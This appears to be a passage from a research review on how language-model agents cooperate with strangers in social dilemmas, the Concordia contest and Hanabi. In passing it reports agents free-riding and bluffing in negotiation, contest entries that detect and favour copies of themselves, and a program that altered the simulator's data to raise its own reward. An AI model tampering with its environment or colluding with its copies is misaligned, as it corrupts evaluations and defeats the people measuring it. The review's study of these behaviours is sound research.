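*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds both games for five players and adds rules that the players have to discover. In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Dark waste has to become medium, then light, before a player can clear it. A player makes a cleaning tool by picking up two of four basic tools in the right order. Only seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs have any effect, which gives about 58 million possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it is worth and how fast it grows back, and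 there are about 60 million possible sets of rules.

An episode consists of five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same rules. The players can't talk to one another or see one another's scores. Each agent sees the area around it, a record of what its own actions have revealed about the rules, and its own notes. After each trial, it rewrites its notes as a short list of lessons and plans to keep for the next trial. This gives it a chance to adapt in context to the rules and the other players.

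The prompts describe the basic dilemma. They state that cleaning helps everyone and that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial, but that only an agent's own points count for it.

Guo and colleagues checked that both games meet the conditions for a dilemma. They told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, and varied the mix. In OpenHarvest, selfish players earned more than cooperators however many of the others cooperated, so the game meets both the greed and fear conditions. In OpenCleanup, a selfish player earned more than a cooperator when the other four players cooperated, but less when the other four were selfish, because apples don't grow unless somebody cleans. OpenCleanup therefore meets only the greed condition. Chicken has the same structure, since the best reply to a driver who won't swerve is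 to swerve. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that the original Clean Up also meets the greed condition, for both people and reinforcement learners.

### Teams of one model

Guo and colleagues first tested eight models, each in a team of five copies of itself. Three were closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna) and five were open. Each team played only three episodes, each with a different random seed, so small differences between models mean little.

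The agents learned the rules of OpenCleanup quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 31% of its steps exploring in the first trial and 1% in later ones, and the average time its teams took to eat their first apple fell from 157 steps to 47. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but returns for several models fell after that.

In nearly every team, the cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. Guo and colleagues measured this by the effective number of cleaners,

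1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²),

where each s is one agent's share of the waste cells that the team cleared. The result is 5 if everyone clears the same amount and 1 if a single agent does all of it.

A fall in the effective number of cleaners could mean free-riding or a sensible division of labour. The measure's description also suggests that it counts only waste turned into water and, if so, it exaggerates how concentrated the cleaning is. In one trial with GPT-6-Sol, an agent saw one teammate clear 12 cells of light waste, another lighten 11 cells of medium waste and a third lighten four cells of dark waste. All three helped to clean the river, but the effective number of cleaners would be 1 if only cleared cells counted.

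The total amount of cleaning is better evidence of whether a team is dividing labour or free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high rate and their returns held steady or rose, which fits a division of labour. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which fits free-riding. In one trial with five copies of GPT-6-Luna, one copy ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. Some agents that had done well without cleaning planned to do the same in the next trial. One wrote: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

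In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard before each trial ended. The table gives the results for teams of each model. The last column is the return divided by the points per apple, which is roughly how many apples each agent ate.

| Model | Payoff rules known by the end | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage | Points per apple | Return per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
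| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

Most models learned a similar share of the payoff rules, but Claude Opus 5.5 used them much better. Its agents also kept the orchard productive for longer by waiting for apples to grow back, but they ate only 12% to 19% more apples than the other models' agents. More of its lead over most of the other models came from picking each apple at the right time than from eating more apples.

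Even the copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did not keep holding back. Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial and less long in later ones. From the third trial on, nearly all of them had concluded that saving apples wasn't worthwhile because others would take them. The prompt did not tell them that the other players were copies of the same model, which had also been inclined to wait at first.

### Five different models in one game

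The mixed arena is the study's cross-play test. Two of the closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, played with three of the open ones: Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model controlled one player, and the study again used three seeds.

In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning over the five trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude kept cleaning even after detecting that one player never did. It earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

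Guo and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the river, but their evidence is incomplete because they did not run the same line-up without Claude. Claude also had help from other players. In one of its notes, it recorded that three of the other four were lightening waste, and it chose to clear the light waste they left. If the measure of cleaning counts only cleared cells, Claude gets the credit for work that several players shared.

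In OpenHarvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams of the other models did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to grow back. After the second trial of one episode, it wrote that "apples held back mostly go to others". Players in this game can zap a rival, who then returns to a starting point and loses 12 steps. Claude tried this on a player that was stripping the patches, but one or two zaps did not stop that player.

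Claude adapted in both games, adjusting its behaviour to what it saw the others do. The selfish best reply also differs between the games. If nobody else cleans in Clean Up, a player does better by cleaning, since otherwise there are no apples to eat, but if everyone else strips the trees in Commons Harvest, a player does better by joining in. Claude may therefore have cleaned out of self-interest rather than generosity. Other players were doing some of the cleaning, though, so we can't tell whether Claude would have earned more by cleaning less.

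Of these adaptations, only cleaning helped to sustain the resource. One player can clear the waste that others leave, but when Claude leaves an apple on the tree, the four other players can still eat it.

### An agent's own return and the group's return

Suppose one player cleans the river and 50 apples grow. The cleaner eats six and the other four players eat 11 each. The cleaner ranks last by individual return, but it would rank first by how much the group would lose without each player, because no apples would grow if it stopped cleaning.

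This also changes what the gap between self-play and cross-play scores means. In Hanabi, when two players score well below what either earns with its own copies, they have usually misunderstood each other. In the arena, Claude's return fell in both games, although its notes show a good understanding of what the others were doing. The models that cleaned least in OpenCleanup earned more than they did with their own copies. Judged by this gap alone, free-riders would look better at playing with strangers than the agent that did most of the cleaning.

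The arena had only one line-up, so its results can't separate a model's effect on the group from the effects of the other four. A fairer test would put each model in the same seat with the same four co-players and measure both its own return and the group's.

### Trained learners in the same dilemmas

*OpenSocialJax* included no trained reinforcement learners, so it doesn't compare language agents with self-play learners. Apart from the language models, the only player was a scripted policy in OpenHarvest that ate apples as fast as it could. All eight models scored higher than this script, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did so clearly. Guo and colleagues say that training learners to adapt to the hidden rules is an open challenge.

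An earlier study, *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), put both kinds of agent in one game. Two language agents played Commons Harvest with two Melting Pot bots, reinforcement learners trained to overharvest and attack. GPT-4 chose the language agents' actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of their other reasoning. The bots earned more on average over ten games, even though they moved half as often as the language agents, but in half of the games at least one language agent beat a bot. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which side stripped more trees.

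The bots were unfamiliar to the language agents but greedy by design, so the test doesn't show how well a language agent works with a learner that is trying to cooperate. It does suggest the language agents were poor at recognising a threat. In a separate experiment with three language agents, Mosquera and colleagues told all three that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two then aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. In other games, agents told to be cooperative rarely attacked anyone and earned the least, apparently because they took cooperation to mean never attacking, even when an attack could protect the trees.

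*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. One group of agents was trained with PPO, the standard algorithm also used as a baseline for Hypothetical Minds, and the other used GPT-4. The two groups played Commons Harvest separately. In some games the researchers removed apples at random, and in others they temporarily added two bots that overharvested. They scored each group by comparing how well the apples, trees and players fared in these games with how well they fared in the same group's undisturbed games.

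The trained learners generally coped better with the loss of apples, and GPT-4 coped better with the bots. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents changed how fast they consumed apples, but the trained learners did not. This is weak evidence that language agents adapt better to unfamiliar co-players. Each condition had only five episodes, and the learners trained for 1.28 million steps, compared with a billion in the original Melting Pot study. The disruptions may not have been equally severe either, because the bots stayed for up to 75 steps with the trained learners and up to 15 rounds with GPT-4, where a round lets every agent carry out a whole plan. A group that manages its orchard badly in undisturbed games also has less reward to lose when the bots arrive.

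*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, replaced the separate baselines with a common one and compared GPT-4 with people instead of trained learners. An overharvesting bot stayed in the game throughout. The GPT-4 groups usually exhausted the apples within 250 steps, even though they could carry lessons from one game to the next. Exchanging messages helped them, but not enough to reach the human level. The human groups kept about 60% of the trees in games four times as long, with slower regrowth. People can therefore sustain an orchard with one overharvesting co-player, though this doesn't show that they could do so with four.

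*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) notes that researchers use mixed-motive games to evaluate agents rather than to train them. Training on these games with ordinary reinforcement learning may not help, since *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that it made language models greedier in social dilemmas.

### Language models that write the policies

Language models can also play these games by writing programs, like the code agents in Hayler and colleagues' study. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python policies for ten players in Gathering and a version of Clean Up where players lose a point each time they use the cleaning beam. Each model revised its program three times based on feedback about its performance. Gemini's programs earned the group 2.75 points per step in Clean Up when the feedback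 included measures such as equality, and 1.79 when it included only the average reward. Gallego attributes this to the ambiguity of a low reward, which can result from too few players cleaning or too many.

A trained learner in the same game scored −0.16, but the comparison is lopsided. The learner was a simple Q-learner, which stores the estimated value of each action in a table. It received eight hand-made features and trained for 1,000 games, whereas the written programs could read the full state of the game, including every player's position, and call ready-made path-finding code.

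More importantly, all ten players ran the same program, so these are self-play scores. The study did mix programs in a test of cheating, where one player's program altered the simulator's data to increase its own reward, but that isn't a test of cooperation with strangers.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) went further and let a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, redesign the prompts, feedback and helper code for the model that writes the policies. The table gives average results in Clean Up when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the policies. An equality score of 1 means all players earned the same.

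| Set-up | Group reward per step | Equality | Return of the worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Redesigned to maximise the group's reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Redesigned to help the worst-off player | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

The programs assigned some players to clean permanently when the gowas to maximize the group's reward. When the goal was to help the worst-off player, most programs rotated cleaning duty using a formula based on each player's number and the current step. Rotation barely reduced the group's reward and made the players' returns nearly equal.

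But a rotation schedule is also a convention. If half the players changed shifts every 50 steps and the other half every 80, the river would sometimes have too many cleaners and sometimes too few. Hayler and colleagues found this kind of clash when programs from different models played together in Narrow Tunnel. Gallego acknowledges that when players share one program, the social dilemma becomes a coordination problem, and leaves games between different programs to future work.

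Other studies of written policies do consider different programs, but they provide little evidence about trained learners. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) compares strategies that language models wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with strategies written by people. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), each program can respond to the others' source code, so the players don't have to infer a stranger's strategy from its behaviour.

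## The Concordia contest: cooperation with unfamiliar characters in natural language

Players in Overcooked, Hanabi and Melting Pot choose from a fixed set of moves. In the Concordia Contest, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, language agents could try anything they could put into words. They haggled, made promises and planned labor strikes with characters their developers knew nothing about. The contest followed the 2023 Melting Pot contest for trained agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners.

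### Scaffolds, game master and hidden scenarios

Concordia is a Google DeepMind software library that works like a tabletop role-playing game. A language model called the game master tells each character what it sees and hears. The character answers with what it wants to do, and the game master decides what happens and describes the result.

Entrants wrote only a scaffold. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the contest report that Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published in December 2025, describes an entry's policy as

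π = LLM(f(o)),

where o is the text the agent receives, f is the entrant's code and LLM is the model the organisers supplied. The code could store memories, do calculations or ask the model several questions before acting, up to a fixed number of calls per step. Every entry used Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams couldn't win by paying for a better model.

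Entrants first tested their agents in public scenarios, with one scored submission a day. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 scenarios that the entrants had not seen, with different times, places, numbers of players and co-players. Each character also had its own memories and personality, so an entrant couldn't write a scaffold for one particular character. But entrants already knew the five kinds of situation, which were the same as in the public scenarios.

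| Setting | What the characters decide | Skills the organisers expected it to require |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Which pub to meet in, when friends have different favourites and a pub may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | The price of fruit, over several rounds of offers | Negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | Whether two villages will ally against raiders and what each will contribute | Negotiation, persuasion |
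| Labour action | Whether to strike for higher wages or keep working | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Reality show | Whether to cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, after a chance to talk | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

The organisers based the background characters on common human behaviour in such situations. Some were naively generous, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only if their partners did. Most were open to cooperation, but a few of the hidden scenarios included characters who were not, to test whether an agent would notice.

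### One negotiation from first offer to score

In one haggling game, an entry called shuqing_bossy played Maeve Parsnipvale, a merchant with some bruised apples to sell. The game master described the situation, the scaffold turned this into a prompt, and Gemma 2 wrote Maeve's reply. Maeve told Linnea, the buyer, that the apples would still make a good pie. She then said she had paid two coins for each but would accept one and a half. Linnea offered one coin, Maeve came down to one and a quarter, and they eventually made a deal.

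A scoring program, also based on a language model, then converted the outcome into a return for each character. To see how this could work, suppose that an apple really cost Maeve one coin, that Linnea can resell it for two, and that the price must lie between these. At a price of 1.25, Maeve gains 0.25 and Linnea gains 0.75. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. For the analysis, Smith and colleagues rescaled each return r to

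score = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min),

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns theoretically possible in the scenario. Here these are 0 and 1, so Maeve scores 0.25.

Maeve's claim to have paid two coins is a bluff here. If it were true, she would have sold at a loss. The organisers also used a language model to summarise each agent's behaviour, and its summary of Maeve included praise for her flexibility and cooperative intent. Such summaries are weak evidence of good bargaining unless the agent's return supports them.

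Because returns in different scenarios aren't directly comparable, the organisers ranked entries by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. It uses only which of two entries did better, not by how much. On the usual Elo scale, an entry with a lead of d points should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Smith and colleagues propose a general method that would score an agent by the share of players who end up cooperating. The contest instead scored each agent by its own return, in scenarios designed so that an agent would do well only by finding mutual gains. That design may not always work, because in the labour scenario a worker who stays at work while enough others strike earns the day's wage and still benefits from a later raise.

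Whether such free-riding benefits the entry depends partly on the mode. In resident mode, most of the workers are copies of the entry, so if it free-rides, the strike will probably fail. In visitor mode, most of the workers are background characters, who may strike without it.

### Scores in the hidden scenarios

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score in the hidden scenarios was 0.426 out of 1. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and the average in one was close to 0.9.

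Smith and colleagues say the overall average leaves considerable room for progress, but how much is unclear. In the haggling example, a buyer and seller who always agree and split the gain equally would each score only 0.5. Maeve could score 1 only if Linnea gained nothing. Such a theoretical maximum is a poor measure of how well two people could cooperate. The contest also had no human players to compare the agents with.

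The Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 results post, *Concordia Contest*, reports that 15 entries beat the best ready-made baseline agent. This matches the Elo ranking, where that baseline, rational_agent, came 16th of 26 with 1477 points. But only five entries were clearly better than the baseline once Smith and colleagues allowed for chance variation. The highest-rated entry had 1588 points, which corresponds to beating the baseline in about 65% of comparisons.

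Several entrants said their agents scored much higher in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones, but the report gives no figures for the drop. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents were overfitted, or too closely adapted, to the public scenarios. The hidden scenarios also included less cooperative characters, which could lower scores even without overfitting. Entrants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest.

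The report doesn't give separate average scores for resident and visitor mode, which makes it hard to tell how well the agents worked with strangers. In resident mode an entry plays mostly with copies of itself, so an average over both modes mixes self-play with cross-play. A private convention can help an entry in resident mode, and at least two teams tried to use this. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock switched strategies depending on whether copies seemed to be present. Neither did well overall, finishing 20th and 23rd.

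### The final round between entries

The top five entries and rational_agent then played a final round with one another. This was the closest the contest came to testing cross-play between separately developed agents.

| Agent | Rank in hidden scenarios | Elo in hidden scenarios | Elo in final round | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1561 | Find common ground without forgetting its own profit |
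| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 1577 | 1538 | Describe the situation and the other agents, then reason as a trusted adviser |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1562 | 1533 | Choose the action with the smallest expected loss |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 1476 | Consider what others are thinking, then act cautiously |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 1459 | – |
| Megamind | 1 | 1588 | 1433 | Choose one of several "expert" personalities to counter the others |

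Ratings from the final compare only these six agents, so they aren't on the same scale as the earlier ones, but the order changed a great deal. Smith and colleagues ranked the entries in the hidden scenarios by five methods, including Elo and several voting systems. Megamind came first or joint first by four methods and second by the other. In the final, it ranked last by Elo, below the baseline, and fourth by three voting systems.

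The winner, taehun_cgcal, had ranked from second to 13th in the hidden scenarios, depending on the ranking method, but it ranked first under all four methods used for the final. So doing well with the organisers' characters did not reliably predict doing well with other teams' agents. Trained Hanabi agents had a similar problem with new kinds of partner.

Megamind may have fallen because simple characters are easier to counter than agents that also reason about their partners. The contest can't confirm this, because nobody tested the parts of the scaffold separately. The final was also small enough that a few unusual games could have changed the order.

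### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest, the organisers labelled the settings with the skills in the first table. Smith and colleagues then estimated how each label affected scores. Five labels (persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour) each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Discouraging antisocial behaviour, which the report's abstract calls norm enforcement, means recognising and punishing players who don't cooperate. A second analysis estimated each entry's abilities. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring ones were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

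These results don't cleanly separate the effects of the eight labels, because the labels describe only five settings. Persuasion applies to every setting except haggling, so its estimated effect depends heavily on how haggling compares with the other settings. Convention following applies only to the reality show, and coordination only to the pubs. If agents did badly in the reality show because they miscalculated the payoffs, the analysis could attribute part of their poor performance to convention following.

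The game records point to more basic problems. Agents got distracted from their task, made selfish choices, or said one thing and did another. Gemma 2 sometimes produced text that had little to do with the situation. An agent that promises to strike and then goes to work has failed to cooperate, but the cause may be a weak model losing track of its plan rather than a poor understanding of the other workers.

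### One model on every side

All the entries used Gemma 2, so differences between them reflect their scaffolds (the code and prompts added to the model), not what different models learned from text. Nobody entered a learner trained from scratch, which would first have had to learn English, so the contest can't show whether pretraining prepares an agent for strangers better than self-play does. The results indicate how much scaffolds could add to one pretrained model, and 20 of the 25 teams didn't clearly beat a ready-made agent.

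The co-players were also language agents, and Gemma 2 is the only model named in the report's account of the evaluation. Agents built on the same model may find the same price fair or the same pub the obvious choice, even if different teams wrote their scaffolds. Different models would probably clash more often, as they did in Hayler and colleagues' signalling games. A contest between them would therefore be a harder test than this one, and games with people might be harder still.

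A game master that is a language model may introduce further errors by misreading an action or steering the story towards agreement. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which used Concordia to study corruption in simulated governments, took several precautions against this. The game master could only react to what the agents did, a consent check stopped one agent from forcing another to act, and a separate model judged the results. The study compared several models, but it did not measure cooperation with strangers.

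No one seems to have published a rerun of the contest scenarios with newer models. After the contest, Vezhnevets and Leibo introduced a new version of the software in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) explains that the game master and the players are now built from interchangeable components. This should make it easier to change one part of a scenario, such as the model behind the co-players, and keep the rest the same.

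### Do language agents need something at stake?

Downes, Milletich and Hirst explain the contest results differently in *Same Method, Different Task*. They argue that a model trained to predict text can describe cooperation but has never gained or lost anything by cooperating. On this view, few contest agents did well across different settings because their strategies came from descriptions rather than experience. The paper also cites a study in which Llama-3-8B's tendency to cooperate was stronger before instruction tuning than after it. This suggests that the tendency came from the original training text, though the evidence covers only one model and one game.

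Their own experiment used three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four agents took supplies from a shared store over eight periods. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period, and left the game if the reserve ran out. An agent would lose 160 units over eight periods, so it had to take an average of about (160 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 per period to survive. Of the 180 agents in this condition, 47 took too little and dropped out.

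Downes and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents followed the cooperative story in the prompt and neglected their own survival. But the experiment didn't really test cooperation. The program granted every request in full, so one agent's choices could not affect another's supplies. The experiment also included no agents trained on the consequences of their actions, and the argument requires such agents.

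The contest is no better suited to testing the explanation. A model that cooperates out of habit might well fail to punish defectors, which would fit the weak results for norm enforcement. But habitual cooperation fits less well with the selfish choices that Smith and colleagues list among the common failures. A small model that often lost track of its goals could have produced both the weak enforcement and the selfish choices.

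## Language models trained further by reinforcement learning

Downes and colleagues argue that language agents cooperate badly because they have never gained or lost anything by cooperating. If so, reinforcement learning should help, since it gives a model that experience. A combined agent could have a prior from human text and skill from practice. But a model that practises with its own copies has the same incentive as any self-play learner to settle on private conventions. Only a test with partners from outside the training can show which effect is stronger, and few studies have run one.

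### A Hanabi learner that reads text

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) introduces R3D2, which trains by ordinary self-play but reads Hanabi as text. Most Hanabi learners receive the state of the game as a string of bits and have one numbered output for each possible action. That format doesn't encode that hinting red and hinting blue are the same kind of move, and its layout changes with the number of players. R3D2 reads a short description of the tokens, the stacks, the other players' hands and what each player knows from hints. It also reads each possible action as a phrase, such as "reveal blue 2" for telling player 2 about blue cards.

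The network has one branch for the description and one for the action. Each begins with two layers of TinyBERT, a very small pretrained language model, followed by a memory of earlier turns. The design comes from a network for text games that calculates

Q(s, a) = f(s) · g(a),

where Q is the expected return from action a in situation s, and f and g turn the two texts into lists of numbers. R3D2 multiplies the two lists element by element and passes the result through further layers to get Q. Because it scores one action at a time, it can play with any number of teammates. Sudhakar and colleagues trained one version for each team size and another on all sizes from two to five players at once.

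In two-player games, R3D2 agents scored about as well with agents from other training runs as with their own copies. Ramesh and colleagues summarise these scores as above 20 points. With three to five players, R3D2 agents trained for a single team size still scored above 15 with agents from other runs. Ordinary self-play and Other-Play learners scored higher than that with their own copies but did badly with agents from other runs.

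The harder test paired R3D2 in two-player games with ordinary self-play learners, Other-Play agents and level 4 Off-Belief agents. R3D2 did better with the Off-Belief agents than the other two kinds did. To find out whether this was due to R3D2 or to the Off-Belief agents, Sudhakar and colleagues compared how well each played with the ordinary self-play learners, the least flexible of the group. R3D2 scored higher with them, and also with the Other-Play agents. The version of R3D2 trained on all team sizes seemed to do better still with agents trained by other algorithms, perhaps because it had been exposed to a wider range of play.

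This is good evidence that self-play doesn't always produce agents that fail with strangers. But the test used only three seeds per method and included no people or human proxies. R3D2 and the ordinary learners share most of their training algorithm, so they may have picked up some of the same habits, whereas Off-Belief Learning is designed to avoid such habits.

The ablations suggest that R3D2's success comes mostly from reading situations and actions as text, rather than from what its language model learned from human text. An intermediate agent that read the situation as text but kept numbered outputs did better with partners trained from other seeds than the ordinary learner did, but worse than R3D2, which also reads the actions as text. One reason may be that two situations that differ only in colour look almost identical as text, which makes it easier to treat the colours alike. Other-Play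 has to teach this by shuffling the colours.

Sudhakar and colleagues also compared the pretrained TinyBERT with the same network starting from random weights. Pretraining made learning considerably faster, but the comparison measured progress in training, not scores with strangers. The agent also learned well only when the language model's weights were updated during training. The experiments therefore support representing the game as text, but they don't show that pretraining gave R3D2 conventions that other players would recognise.

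### Instructions that select a convention

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) used a language model more directly, to steer a learner towards a convention that a person had described. They illustrate why this is needed with a game called Say-Select. Five balls are each worth 1 point or −1, and only Alice can see which. Each turn, she says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table, now worth −1. Most people would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. But self-play can just as easily learn that "3" means ball 5, since any consistent code earns full points.

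In Hu and Sadigh's method, Instructed RL, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the partner's last move, and gives a probability p(a) for each action. The learner then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + λ log p(a),

where h is what it has seen so far and λ sets the weight of the instruction. When two codes earn the same return, the second term breaks the tie. For Say-Select, the instruction told Bob to select the same number as his partner, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, supplied the probabilities. In all ten training runs, the pair learned the natural code. GPT-J could not work out when Bob should stop, and the instruction didn't mention it, so the learner got that part from the rewards.

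Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions for Hanabi agents, one to play cards that the partner had pointed out by colour and the other to play cards pointed out by rank. For each possible move by the partner, a version of GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to whether each type of move in response fitted the instruction. Hu and Sadigh stored these answers before training, so the finished agent plays without a language model. The agents came to rely mainly on the type of hint they were told to use, and they scored as well as agents without instructions.

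Ten people then each played three games: one with an agent trained without instructions, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 |
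| Instruction shown to the person | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 |

Telling people the instruction raised the average by almost 11 points, which is unlikely to be chance even with so few games. But playing this way isn't zero-shot coordination, because the two sides had agreed on a convention beforehand. When people didn't know the instruction, they got no visible benefit from the language model's part in the training. Language helped here because one or two sentences could describe the convention to a person.

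The agents without instructions also show that scores with other seeds may not predict how well an agent plays with people. They averaged 23.77 with one another across training runs, but lost half their games with people. They probably agreed so well because Hu and Sadigh began every run from a level 1 Off-Belief agent. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* describes R3D2's equal scores with copies and other seeds as a first for Hanabi agents trained by self-play. Hu and Sadigh's earlier agents came within 0.2 points of the same result, though with help from Off-Belief Learning.

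Hu and Sadigh also tested adding the instruction only after training, by applying the language model's probabilities to a finished agent. The agent's self-play score fell, and it cooperated hardly any better with agents trained on that instruction.

### Training a small model on Hanabi moves

R3D2 and Instructed RL both train a small network for one game. Another approach is to train a language model that can already hold a conversation. The simplest way is to have it imitate a good player, but the results in Hanabi were modest. Sudhakar and colleagues collected games in which Off-Belief agents scored more than 20 points and trained several models to choose the same moves. BERT, a small model from 2018, averaged about 10 points. A version of GPT-2 predicted the agents' moves better but averaged only about 4.5. LLaMA-7B also played poorly, although the researchers trained only a small set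 of added weights for it.

Ramesh and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate games played by two stronger language models, o3 and Grok-3-mini. This raised its average score by about 21%. It began to give early hints about 1s and to play those cards, which it had rarely done before. In games with four or five players, it sometimes played overconfidently and lost all the team's lives early.

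Reinforcement learning starting from the original model worked much better. The researchers used about 6,000 positions from o3's games, with every legal move rated between −1 and 1. Qwen3-4B made 16 attempts at each position, and training reinforced those rated higher than the others. Its average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 points with the Sherlock scaffold (156%) and from about 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft (388%), within about three points of o4-mini in both scaffolds.

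Qwen3-4B trained without a partner, on stored positions in which all the other players were o3. Ramesh and colleagues then tested it with new decks, but only in teams of its own copies, and did not include it in their cross-play test. The improvement could come from better card-counting and fewer blunders, which would help with any partner, or from learning o3's habits, which might not. Testing one trained copy in a team with o3 and another in a team with Gemini 2.5 Pro would help distinguish these explanations.

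There is some evidence that the training improved coordination beyond Hanabi. In a guessing game, ten agents each name a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what they guessed, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low. If everyone reacts equally strongly to "too low", the total overshoots. The trained model won 73% of 200 games, compared with 61% before training. In a repeat, the figures were 71.5% and 60.5%. A difference that large in both runs is unlikely to be luck. But each of these teams also consisted of copies of a single model, so the results show better coordination in an unfamiliar game but don't test coordination with unfamiliar players.

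In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by live self-play in several competitive and cooperative games, including Hanabi. They then put it into existing systems in which several language models solve problems together. They report gains of up to 10.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3.5% on average across all the tests. Self-play in games evidently didn't stop the model from working in a team on other tasks. However, the right answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the partner, so these tests provide little evidence about conventions.

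Slides from the NICS-efc Lab (2026) report that two models trained against fixed opponents became too closely adapted to them. One learned tic-tac-toe against a search program, and the other learned a simplified form of poker against an equilibrium strategy. So training against only one opponent, even a strong one, can prepare a model poorly for others.

### How ordinary training makes models greedy

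Training can damage cooperation in Hanabi only by making players misunderstand each other, but in a social dilemma it can also change whether they try to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games of ten rounds each.

The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. Each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then both state how many coins they want. A player who asks for p coins while the other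 asks for q receives

10 × p / max(10, p + q).

If both players always ask for all ten coins, each gets five and averages (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5 points per round. If they tell the truth and give every coin to the player who values it more, each averages 50.

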